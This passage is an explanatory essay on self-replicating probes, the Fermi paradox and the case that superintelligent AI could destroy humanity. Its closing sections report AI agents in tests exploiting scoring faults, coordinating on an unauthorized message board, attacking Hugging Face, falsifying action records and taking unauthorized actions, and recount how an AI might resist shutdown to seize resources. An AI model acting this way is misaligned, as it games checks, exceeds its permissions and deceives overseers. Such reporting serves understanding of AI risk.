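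*Slowing down.* A launcher at home can speed the probe up, but the probe must carry whatever it needs to stop. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at a fraction u of the speed of light, and the probe has to lose a speed v, then

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(artanh(v/c) / u)

For their fusion rocket, u is 0.084. At 80 per cent of the speed of light, artanh(0.8) is 1.10, which divided by 0.084 gives about 13. The probe must weigh about e¹³, or 450,000, times as much as its payload. Landing 30 grams takes 13.6 tonnes, which they rounded up to 15. Because the speed is in the exponent, stopping from 99 per cent of light speed with the same rocket would take more than a billion tonnes. For that speed they switched to an antimatter rocket, which needs only a few kilograms.

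*Dust.* At 99 per cent of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits as hard as a grenade. The number of probes to launch so that one can expect to arrive is

R = e^(d × A × ρ)

where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the number of dangerous specks per unit of volume. The paper gives the greatest distance as 4.09 megaparsecs, which is a slip for gigaparsecs, a thousand times as far. (A parsec is 3.26 light-years.) With megaparsecs, the formula says that one probe is enough. With gigaparsecs it gives a little over 30, as the paper does, and the authors allowed 40. For slower probes they allowed two per galaxy.

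They consider dust one of the two weakest points in the design, along with rocket efficiency. Ten times as much dust would raise the number of probes needed for the farthest galaxies from about 30 to about 30¹⁰, or several hundred trillion. But by their formula, even with that much dust, a galaxy 100 million parsecs away, far outside our local group of galaxies, would need only two or three probes, although they feared that it would be hard even to leave the group.

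The probe's frontal area worries me more. The calculation assumes one square centimetre, but a 15-tonne probe that narrow, with the density of water, would be 150 kilometres long. A shorter, wider craft with a frontal area of one square metre would have an exponent 10,000 times as large, and no number of spares could make up for that. Such a craft would need a good shield. At 15 tonnes it could carry one, and the paper suggests some designs, but the calculation doesn't include shielding.

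*Targets.* The expansion of space limits how far each probe can get.

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Farthest reach, in today's distances | Galaxies within reach | Probes to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million | 231 million |
| 80% | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million | 1.52 billion |
| 99% | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.13 billion | 165 billion |

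### Taking Mercury apart

The energy for the launches comes from a Dyson swarm, a vast number of collectors orbiting the Sun. The lightest design uses thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines. Armstrong and Sandberg would build it from Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to just under four kilograms per square metre, equivalent to an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. (A complete swarm there would also leave Earth in the dark.)

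The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They turn a third of the sunlight into useful power, and a tenth of that power throws material into space. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, this lifts about a million tonnes in the first year. If half of that material is usable, it can make about 130 square kilometres of collectors, which beam more power back to Mercury to lift more material.

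Turning each load into working collectors takes five years, and this delay determines how fast the work goes, much as the generation time does in Ord's account of self-improvement. Halving the efficiency of the collectors would add only about five years. In the simulation, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

Those last four years look impossible to me because of heat. Pulling Mercury apart takes at least 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If the process also released that much waste heat at the planet over four years, the surface would have to be hotter than 7,000 K to radiate it away, compared with about 5,800 K for the surface of the Sun. Keeping Mercury below 1,000 K would stretch the job to more than 10,000 years, unless the builders could radiate the heat from a much larger area. The paper mentions the problem of cooling the core, but not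 this one. Ten thousand years is still very short compared with a flight between galaxies.

Mercury might not be the best place to start. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes manufacturing the swarm on Mars instead, because Mars is easier to reach and land on. But sunlight is weaker there. The paper says that a collector at Mars's distance from the Sun needs 23 times the area of one at Mercury's, although the inverse-square law gives about 15.

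### Where the six hours come from

A 15-tonne probe at 80 per cent of light speed carries 9 × 10²⁰ joules, so 1.52 billion of them need about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The swarm captures a third of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the launchers turn half of what they receive into motion:

1.37 × 10³⁰ ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁶ × ⅓ × ½) = 21,600 seconds, or six hours

The paper compares four designs. One has no rocket and would rely on the expansion of space to slow it down before it reached the most distant galaxies.

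| Rocket for stopping | Probe mass | Total energy | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 1.1 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 1.4 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 5.3 × 10²⁹ J | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 1 kg | 9.1 × 10²⁸ J | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The probe masses are for the 30-gram replicator. Another error in the paper's table is the energy of one rocketless probe, given as 5.47 × 10¹⁸ joules, which is ten times too large. The correct figure, 5.47 × 10¹⁷ joules, agrees with the paper's total.

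The six hours are a measure of energy and not a realistic schedule, since launching 1.52 billion probes in that time would take 70,000 launches a second. A magnetic gun that accelerated the probes at 100,000 times Earth's gravity would also need a barrel about as long as the distance from Mercury to the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg mention lasers and particle beams as alternatives that need no barrel. They concede that dust inside our Galaxy might rule out launching straight from the Sun, and the probes would then first have to set up bases a few thousand parsecs (roughly 10,000 light-years) outside the Galaxy.

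Replacing the 30-gram replicator with a 500-tonne one multiplies the energy needed by about 17 million, so the swarm would have to devote its entire output to the task for 11,400 years instead of six hours. A civilisation would need a serious reason to do that. But 11,400 years is less than a millionth of the age of the Universe, so the main conclusion still holds with a replicator as heavy as Freitas's seed, provided that the replicator works.

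### Would it work on arrival?

The acorn is good evidence that a small seed can build something big, but it grows in soil that supplies water and nutrients, and takes its carbon from the air. A replicator on an asteroid would have to extract everything from rock in a vacuum, and then build mirrors, launchers and computers. I would not rule out a 30-gram replicator, but the natural examples are far from showing that one could work.

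Surviving the journey is harder. Botanists have grown a palm from a date seed about 2,000 years old, but flights to distant galaxies would take billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that anything inert enough to survive a trip between stars can probably survive a longer one. However, they also expect the probe to repair minor damage on the way, so it would need power the whole time and would not be inert.

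Some of their fuels would not last either. Uranium-235, which powers the fission rocket, loses half its atoms every 700 million years, so a probe flying at half the speed of light to a galaxy a billion light-years away would arrive with less than a fifth of its fuel. The fusion rocket burns tritium, half of which decays every 12 years, but it decays into helium-3, which is also a good fusion fuel, so that rocket might still work. The fission rocket would need something longer-lived, such as thorium, which a reactor can turn into usable uranium on arrival.

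The authors say that most of their requirements have alternatives like these, which makes the design robust. That is fair for fuel, but full automation seems to have no alternative, because nobody would be there to do the remaining jobs. Running an entire industrial economy without people, starting from bare rock, doesn't sound basic, although Oxford University's *Silence in the sky* describes the technology required as "advanced automation or basic artificial intelligence".

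### Parts that are hard to make

Nobody has built a machine that can make all its own parts from raw materials. NASA's study *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* left open whether the Moon's known materials and existing processing methods would be enough for a factory to copy itself. Ellery, at Carleton University in Canada, points to the RepRap, a 3D printer that can print many of its own plastic parts. His group has gone further and printed most of an electric motor, although people still had to help assemble it. Motors matter because they move nearly every machine in a factory, from diggers to robot arms.

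Computers are the main obstacle, as they were for Freitas. Modern chips require extremely pure materials and an enormous supply chain. Ellery proposes going back to vacuum tubes, which need only a handful of materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass. Tubes are bulky, so he would wire them into simple neural networks to save space. By 2022 his group had not printed a tube.

The craft needs an extremely capable mind, but the computers it could most easily build are among the least capable. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that partial copying is enough, with machines that repair themselves, scavenge, carry spare modules and launch new probes only from well-developed bases. A probe could make its own heavy structures and carry chips from home. This would extend its range, but the chips would eventually run out unless some of the bases grew into full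 industries that could make more.

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, is far more optimistic about speed than Freitas was. He starts with a 10-tonne factory module on the Moon that makes two copies of itself every six months. The number of modules triples every six months, so after 13 rounds, or six and a half years, there are about 1.5 million of them. Together they could produce 90 million tonnes a year, more than the annual steel output of the United States. The arithmetic is right, but the six months are an assumption, because no such module exists to test it on.

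### Copying errors

Small copying mistakes could build up over generations until the probes stopped working. The biologist Axel Kowald suggested in 2015 that such an "error catastrophe" might explain why we see no probes. Ellery replies that engineers can make copying as accurate as they like by storing extra information to detect and correct mistakes.

He is clearly right about stored plans. Freitas's seed carries six copies of its nine trillion bits, and its computers read two copies at a time and consult a third if the two disagree. If one bit in a million goes wrong in each copy, independently of the other copies, a majority vote among three copies leaves about 27 wrong bits. A vote among five leaves about a 1 in 11,000 chance of any wrong bits.

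Ellery calculates that 24 generations would produce enough probes for every star in the Galaxy, and that they could spread across it in about a million years at a tenth of the speed of light. Crossing the Galaxy could take far more generations, however, because a line of probes that stops every ten light-years makes about 10,000 stops. At 1,000 years a stop, Freitas's design would add ten million years to the journey, and the last probe would be about 10,000 generations removed from the first. With five copies of the plans, that many generations would produce about one wrong bit, and with seven there would almost certainly be none. Armstrong and Sandberg avoid the long chain by aiming a probe at every target from the start, so that two or three generations are enough.

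Physical wear is harder to correct by voting. A worn lathe makes slightly worse parts, including parts for the next lathe, even if the plans are perfect. Ellery relies on precise measurement and calibration, which should work if the machines check themselves against a standard that doesn't wear, such as a wavelength of light.

An intelligent probe might also change its plans on purpose. Ellery would prevent this by storing its control software in a form it cannot rewrite and limiting how many generations it can produce. But he also says a probe must be able to adapt to unfamiliar surroundings, which implies learning. A superintelligence that wanted to spread might not accept such limits.

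### What would probes leave behind?

Any probes that visited the Solar System might have left traces, but researchers have rarely looked for them. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that the scientific literature has paid little attention to alien artefacts here. In 2022 Ellery thought that large deposits of clay on asteroids might be evidence of past mining. By 2025 he was less hopeful, because an efficient replicator would recycle nearly everything, and anything it left would look natural.

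Ellery now thinks the Moon is a better place to search. It has useful metals, and enough gravity to make handling materials easier than on an asteroid. A factory there would need power through the two-week lunar night, and he expects it to come from thorium reactors. Their waste would leave unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium in the soil. Scientists found a natural reactor that ran in Gabon about 1.8 billion years ago in a similar way, when uranium from a mine turned out to contain unusually little uranium-235.

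He also suggests that visitors might have buried a self-copying machine on the Moon in return for the materials they took, but no evidence supports this. Cameras in lunar orbit have mapped the surface at half a metre per pixel, and their images show no alien machinery, which is relevant to the question of why we have seen no sign of aliens. The cameras could not have seen anything buried, however, and small impacts would have destroyed or covered most surface equipment within 300 million years. The thorium test needs sensitive instruments on the ground, so the first people to carry it out may be prospectors looking for fuel.

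## If machine minds can fill the Universe, why does the sky look empty?

At lunch in Los Alamos in 1950, Enrico Fermi and his colleagues had been talking about flying saucers when he asked where everybody was. The Fermi question is why we see no sign of other civilisations, given how old and large the Universe is. Von Neumann probes make this question harder to answer. If one working probe can fill a galaxy with copies of itself, ours should be full of machines unless every civilisation that arose in it failed to launch one or chose not to.

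### Why aren't they here already?

The astronomer Michael Hart made this into an argument in 1975. In 1980 Frank Tipler, who later proposed the Omega Point, strengthened it by adding self-copying probes. It goes like this:

1. Even slow craft could spread across the Galaxy in about 100 million years.
2. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so there has been time to do this a hundred times over.
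3. If anyone had launched such probes, they would have reached the Solar System by now.
4. They are not here.
5. So nobody in the Galaxy has launched them.

Tipler went on to conclude that no other intelligent beings exist, but this also assumes that any civilisation able to launch such probes would do so. Step 4 is weaker than it looks too, because hardly anyone has searched the Solar System for small, dead probes.

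The failure to detect radio signals is a separate and weaker puzzle. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) reports that most people who search for signals aren't puzzled by it, because they have searched so little of the sky.

Replying to Tipler in 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that a machine that copies itself without limit would endanger its makers too, so a sensible civilisation wouldn't build one. The physicist S. Jay Olson answered in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) that this objection applies only to probes with very primitive instructions. A civilisation could tell its probes when to stop.

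Sagan and Newman also suggested that probes might have bypassed the Solar System because intelligence was evolving here, or that some civilisations might have built probes that hunt other probes. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), the astronomer David Kipping finds neither idea convincing. The first would require everyone in the Galaxy to agree to leave us alone, even though a message can take 100,000 years to cross it. As for the second, a 2019 study found that predatory probes generally wouldn't reduce the number of ordinary ones by much.

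Their best reply was that expansion might be slow and patchy, like a liquid soaking into uneven ground, which could leave us in a gap. Published estimates of the time needed to settle the Galaxy range from under a million years to ten billion. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that most are near ten million. But gaps are more likely if the settlers are living things looking for pleasant planets than if they are machines that need only metal and sunlight, which would have less reason to skip a star.

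### Kipping's model

Tipler thought that probes should have filled most of the Universe too, but he never calculated how cosmic expansion would slow them down. Kipping did this in June 2026 with a deliberately simple model. It has three parameters: how often a galaxy launches self-spreading machines (λ), how fast they travel (u, as a share of the speed of light), and the earliest date anyone could have launched them. In the model, once machines reach a galaxy, no new civilisation arises there. This section uses "filled" for what Kipping calls an "infected" galaxy.

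The filled fraction of the Universe is

f = 1 − e^(−X)

where X is the average number of launches that would have reached a given galaxy by now. If arrivals are independent and X is their average number, the chance that a galaxy has had none is e^(−X). X has two parts:

X = λT + (4π/3) × n × λ × u³ × ∫ D(t)³ dt

The first part counts launches from within the galaxy during the time T since launches became possible. The second counts launches from elsewhere that were early and close enough to arrive. Here n is the number of galaxies in a given volume, and D(t) is how far light has travelled since date t, measured in today's distances. The integral runs from the earliest launch date to the present.

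Kipping used two starting dates. The earlier is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, because Earth took about that long to produce a technological species. The later, 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, adds 2.8 billion years for the first rocky planets to form. That figure comes from Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old with five planets smaller than Earth, which shows that rocky planets existed by then.

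| Speed | Earliest launch after the Big Bang | Launches needed to fill half the Universe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | one per 240,000 galaxies |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | one per million galaxies |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | one per billion galaxies |

These numbers are small because each launch affects so many galaxies. In the middle row, the average launch would have reached nearly 700,000 galaxies by now. If one galaxy in a million produces a launch, which is one launch per 100 quadrillion (10¹⁷) stars, X is about 0.7 and half the galaxies are filled. Expanding ten times as fast covers a thousand times the volume, so a thousandth as many launches would fill the same share of galaxies.

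X is 0.69 when half the galaxies are filled and 6.9 when 99.9 per cent are, so a tenfold increase in the launch rate would take the Universe from half filled to almost full. That is a narrow range, because nobody knows the launch rate to within many powers of ten. The filled fraction also rises with time, because old fronts keep growing while new ones start. If half the Universe were filled today, Kipping's formula gives nearly 90 per cent in five billion years and about 98 per cent in ten billion, which is a short time compared with the trillions of years for which the smallest stars will shine.

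### We could only have evolved in a gap

If machines prevent new civilisations wherever they go, we can't infer from their absence here that launches are rarer than one per million galaxies. Every young civilisation would find itself in a place the machines had not reached, whether they had filled 1 per cent of the Universe or 99.9 per cent.

How much we can learn from our existence therefore depends on how we should reason about being observers, and philosophers disagree about this. Kipping considered three rules for this reasoning.

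Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Even if machines had filled almost everything, a large enough Universe would still have gaps, and all the observers like us would be in them. So our existence alone gives us almost no information about how much of the Universe machines have filled, and the cosmic version of Tipler's argument is much weaker.

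The Self-Indication Assumption gives more weight to theories on which more observers like us exist. If launches are very rare, civilisations are probably rare too. If launches are very common, machines leave almost no room for new civilisations. Kipping assumed that civilisations arise in proportion to launches, so the number of observers is proportional to λe^(−X), where λ sets how many civilisations arise and e^(−X) is the share of space still free. This number is greatest when X is 1 and 63 per cent of the Universe is filled. If 99.9 per cent were filled, there would be less than a fiftieth as many observers.

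Under the third rule, you count moments of experience instead of observers, so a civilisation that lasts longer counts for more. Kipping's rough calculation then favours a high launch rate, in a Universe where many civilisations arise but machines soon overrun them. Some of those machines would be on their way to us. Kipping cautions that a proper calculation would have to include how long stars and civilisations last.

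Kipping also uses the Self-Indication Assumption, a rule that favors theories with more observers, to argue that such machines probably exist. Under this rule we should expect a crowded Universe, yet the sky is quiet, so something must be keeping the number of observers down. Spreading machines would do that, though Kipping admits that other things would too. The rule is also controversial. Bostrom pointed out that it would let a philosopher settle a dispute between two theories of the Universe without making any observations, by choosing the theory with a trillion times as many people in it.

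### Would we see them coming?

We can look at other galaxies as well as reflect on our own existence. In Olson's model, expanding civilisations appear at random places and grow as spheres, like bubbles in water coming to the boil. He assumes that they visibly change the regions they take over, for example by building Dyson swarms, which give off waste heat.

*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) applies the Self-Indication Assumption to this model and finds that, if civilisations expand at a speed v, the chance that at least one is visible from Earth is 1 − v³/c³, where c is the speed of light. Light that set out at any given past date could have reached us by now from anywhere within a certain sphere. Machines that set out at the same date could have reached us only from a smaller sphere inside it, with v³/c³ of the volume. Since they haven't arrived,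 any civilisation we can see must have started in the shell between the two.

| Expansion speed | Chance that at least one is visible | Average number visible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 99.9% | 999 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 7 |
| 80% | 49% | 0.95 |
| 99% | 3% | 0.03 |

Machines that travel at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after the light that could reveal them. If they also wait a long time before changing anything visible, we may see no sign of them before they arrive.

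Olson's result also shows that Kipping's 63 per cent has little value as a forecast. Olson began by treating every power of ten for the appearance rate as equally likely. His formulas then imply that every filled fraction from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. So 63 per cent corresponds to the most favoured launch rate, but the rule gives no reason to expect the Universe to be about that full.

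Astronomers have barely begun to test this. Sandberg and his co-authors cite an infrared survey of 100,000 galaxies, none of which was turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat. Most of Olson's civilisations would be much farther away than those galaxies. If a deep survey of the whole sky found nothing, that would be strong evidence against slow, visible expansion or against the Self-Indication Assumption, but we would learn very little about machines that travel at 99 per cent of the speed of light.

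### Grabby aliens

Robin Hanson and three colleagues approached the question by asking why humans appeared so early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last two thousand times as long. If planets around those stars can support life, most civilisations should arise in the distant future.

The puzzle becomes much harder if evolution had to pass several "hard steps", each likely to take longer than a planet stays habitable, an idea the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. The chance of completing n such steps in time T is proportional to Tⁿ, so with six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues calculate that over 99 per cent of advanced life should then appear after today, unless there were fewer than three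 hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years.

Their explanation is that civilisations like ours have to appear before "grabby" ones fill the Universe. Grabby civilisations spread quickly, change the look of the space they control and prevent others from arising there. The model has three parameters: the rate at which grabby civilisations appear, their speed and the power n. The team estimated the rate by treating our own date as a typical one for a grabby civilisation to begin, and estimated n from the history of life on Earth. They inferred that grabby civilisations spread at more than half the speed of light, because we see none and slower ones would look enormous in our sky.

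On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the Universe, and our descendants would meet such a civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years.

The model gives little hope of finding a quiet civilisation nearby. If grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones, and a quiet one lasts a million years, there would have to be more than ten thousand quiet civilisations for each grabby one for even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our Galaxy, and more than ten million for one to be active there now. So if the Galaxy has many civilisations, only a tiny fraction of them become grabby, which makes it less likely that our own descendants will ever leave it.

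Mills and colleagues challenge the idea that there were any hard steps. The usual candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which people take as a sign that it was improbable, though there are other explanations.

- *Lost lineages.* The ancestors of plants acquired their chloroplasts more than a billion years ago by absorbing bacteria, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, and if they had lived and died out in the distant past, we would probably have no idea.
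- *Winners that block the way.* Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life began. Life could have been likely to start and still have started only once.
- *Late opportunities.* If Earth's environment could not support animals or people until recently, our late arrival needs no explanation in terms of luck.

Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to hard steps but do not claim to have refuted them. If they are right, the extreme version of Hanson's puzzle disappears, though a milder one remains as long as planets around small, long-lived stars are habitable. The Fermi question would also become harder to answer, because evolution would be more likely to produce minds like ours. Kipping's model avoids this dispute because it does not include hard steps.

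### How surprising is an empty sky?

Most people who find the silence surprising begin with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate how many detectable civilisations are in the Galaxy. The factors include the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins and the number of years a civilisation lasts. People usually put in a best guess for each one.

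Sandberg and colleagues use an invented example to show what is wrong with this. Suppose that nine factors determine whether a star has a civilisation, and that we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying the nine guesses together gives one civilisation per billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

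If each factor is picked at random from its range, and this is repeated many times, the galaxy turns out empty 21 per cent of the time. A few factors are often very small, and one small factor makes the whole product small. The average is still 100 civilisations, but a minority of very crowded galaxies accounts for much of it.

The real uncertainties are far larger. Nobody knows how likely life is to begin on a suitable planet, and the team argues that reasonable estimates span at least 200 powers of ten. With realistic ranges for all seven factors, they got an average of 27 million civilisations in the Galaxy, but a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in it and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable Universe. When they also counted the silence as evidence, the chances rose to between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the Galaxy and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable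 Universe. Failed searches for signals hardly changed the result, but the absence of settlers changed it a great deal.

The exact percentages depend on the ranges, which the team partly had to choose. But when they used only other scientists' published guesses, mixed at random, they still found a 30 per cent chance that the Galaxy is otherwise empty, which is high enough to make the silence unsurprising.

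It also answers Kipping's worry that the launch rate looks finely tuned, because it must be below about 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years for us to exist. If the chance of life beginning could be anywhere across 200 powers of ten, a rate that small is not surprising.

### Is AI the filter?

Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation that fills galaxies. We are already past the filter if it is the origin of life, but we may not survive it if it comes later.

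The radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that AI is the great filter. He argues that AI advances much faster than space travel, so civilisations develop superintelligence while they still live on one planet. He thinks they then destroy themselves with AI-controlled weapons, or the superintelligence destroys them, so they last only 100 to 200 years after inventing radio. Using optimistic values in the Drake equation, Garrett calculates that one civilisation arises in the Galaxy per century. Only one or two would then exist at any time, which would explain why radio searches have found nothing.

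But a superintelligence that destroyed its makers would still exist, and Garrett himself says that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy. Olson lists an AI accident as a possible cause of cosmic expansion, since a self-improving system with a crude goal, such as maximizing its own performance, might have no reason to stop at the edge of its galaxy. So AI explains the absence of visitors only if it destroys its makers and then dies out or stays at home.

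To explain the empty sky, AI would also have to stop almost every civilisation. At one new civilisation per century, 50 million would arise over five billion years. If AI stopped 99 per cent of them, 500,000 would survive, and the Hart-Tipler argument requires only one.

Garrett's idea works best for AI that is dangerous but not yet self-sufficient. An AI-controlled war could kill everyone before machines could run mines, power stations and chip factories alone, and the machines would then stop working too. Such a period is easy to imagine, because today's machines are far from being able to copy themselves. But some civilisations would presumably survive by being careful or lucky, or by settling other planets before they built advanced AI. Ellery correctly notes that the criticism of hard steps doesn't apply to filters that lie in the future, but this only shows that Garrett's filter is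 possible.

### Quiet machines

Machines may be spreading through space in a way that is hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a 2026 paper by Sergey Ivliev, proposes this kind of "quiet" expansion. It responds partly to the astronomer Sergei Popov, who had argued that rational AI would see no point in a galactic empire because the motives for building one are mostly prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees, but thinks a rational AI would still want backups, because a civilisation around one star can lose everything in a single disaster. Small probes carrying archives, genetic records and repair equipment would protect against this using very few resources.

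Ivliev imagines 10-kilogram probes travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light. Each needs about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, roughly the energy that sunlight delivers to a square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. By launching one a year, a civilisation could send a probe to each of the 10,000 or so nearest stars in 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. They would use little power, stay dormant for long periods and leave living planets alone. Ellery describes a more sinister possibility, that civilisations keep quiet because they fear attack from one another and use hidden probes to spy.

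Quiet machines would undermine the earlier reasoning about observers. Kipping, Olson and Hanson all count only observers outside the space that expanding machines control. But if the machines leave living planets alone and stay out of sight, we could have evolved inside their territory. We could then infer very little about them from our existence or the dark sky.

Ivliev thinks that old civilisations capable of this probably never arose within reach of us, because otherwise we would expect to find a few of their artefacts. That conclusion seems premature when so few people have looked. Quiet expansion has the same weakness as Sagan and Newman's replies and the sleeping civilisations of the aestivation hypothesis. Each explains an empty-looking sky only if *nobody* expands loudly. Hanson's reasoning about the frontier implies that a single kind of machine that grabbed everything it could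 would end up with most of the Galaxy.

### What silence can say about the Singularity

The sky's apparent emptiness is good evidence that at least one of three beliefs is wrong: that civilisations are common, that most of them reach a Singularity, and that the resulting machines usually spread and visibly change whole galaxies. The exception is if the machines travel so fast that nobody sees them before they arrive. We can't tell from the silence which belief is wrong, because a superintelligence that stayed on its home planet would look the same to us as a planet where life never got beyond bacteria.

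The empty sky is poor evidence that superintelligence is impossible, or that it will kill us. If no other civilisation has evolved, none has tried to build superintelligence, and the empty sky is no evidence of how such attempts usually end. When Sandberg and colleagues counted the silence as evidence, their middle estimate of how often life begins fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while their estimate of how long civilisations last fell by a factor of two at most. The silence mostly lowers the estimate for the factor we knew least about, which is how often life begins.

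The team found that their conclusion could fail if advances in biology reduced the uncertainty about the steps already behind us to less than seven powers of ten. If a lander on Mars found life that had begun independently of life on Earth, the origin of life could hardly be the rare step. Complex cells or intelligence might still be rare, but the silent sky would then be a much better reason to worry about what happens to civilisations that build superintelligent machines.

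## How could such minds destroy life on Earth?

A superintelligence would not have to hate anyone to destroy life on Earth. In the usual argument, it kills people because they are in its way or because it has another use for what keeps them alive. The argument has four steps:

1. A very capable mind can have almost any goal.
2. Whatever the goal is, it usually helps to survive and to control more resources.
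3. Training does not reliably give an AI the goal its makers intended.
4. If AI improves itself quickly, people have little time to notice the mistake and fix it.

The steps about goals and resources are philosophical and have changed little since 2012. People who work on AI disagree mostly about training and time.

### Clever minds with foolish goals

Bostrom (2012) gives the standard defence of step 1 in *The Superintelligent Will*. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that a mind's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent AI could care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

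Bostrom argues that a very clever mind could still pursue a goal as pointless as counting sand. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, for example at getting all his dental work scheduled for Tuesdays. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that move anyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan very well without understanding them.

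The thesis is only about which minds are possible, so we can't use it to predict which goals the minds that companies build are likely to have. Bostrom also guessed that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build than human-like values. That was reasonable in 2012, but developers now train their models on an enormous amount of human writing, and the models pick up human concepts long before anyone gives them a task. The minds that companies build are therefore not a random sample of all possible minds.

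### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would share certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom quotes this definition but dislikes the word "drive". He points out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, but people with very different aims all do it because the alternative is worse.

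Suppose an AI's goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It will calculate more of them if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and more still if it has more computers. People could switch it off, and they occupy a planet that it could turn into computers. It might cooperate with them for years because this helps it reach its goal. Bostrom argues that it would turn on them as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying them.

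Giving an AI a modest goal doesn't obviously make it safer. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. It can't be certain that it counted them correctly, so it counts again, and then acquires better counting equipment. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the AI cares about nothing else and loses nothing by checking, it has no reason to stop.

That last condition matters a lot. A person who has to make 32 paperclips counts them once or twice and then stops. Bostrom also lists exceptions. For example, an AI with powerful rivals might find grabbing resources too risky, or might change its own goals so that others can trust it in a deal.

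Yudkowsky answers that companies won't settle for an easygoing AI, because they are trying to sell one that can cure cancer. In 2024 he pointed to o1, an OpenAI model trained to keep trying different approaches to hard problems. In one security test, the program that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. o1 kept trying, and used a separate fault in the test to start the program and make it output the answer.

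A much larger example came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorized message board. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they wanted to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified material, all of it on a small scale.

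Nobody had asked these agents to find allies, gather intelligence or hide evidence. They did so because it helped them pursue another goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. However, the agents were only trying to get a passing score, which is far from wanting the Solar System. METR's knowledge of the incident is also incomplete. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so many long transcripts to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

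Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had this problem. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which the company's Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking for those tests. The company blames its own security practices, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

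### The case that everyone dies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, present the whole argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main point about training is that engineers grow a modern AI instead of designing it. The engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well on the training tasks, and nobody writes down its goals. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour afterwards.

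They compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar helped because sugar supplies energy. People ended up wanting sweetness for its own sake, and then invented sweeteners with no energy in them. They also invented contraception. An alien who knew only that selection favours leaving more descendants would not have predicted either invention.

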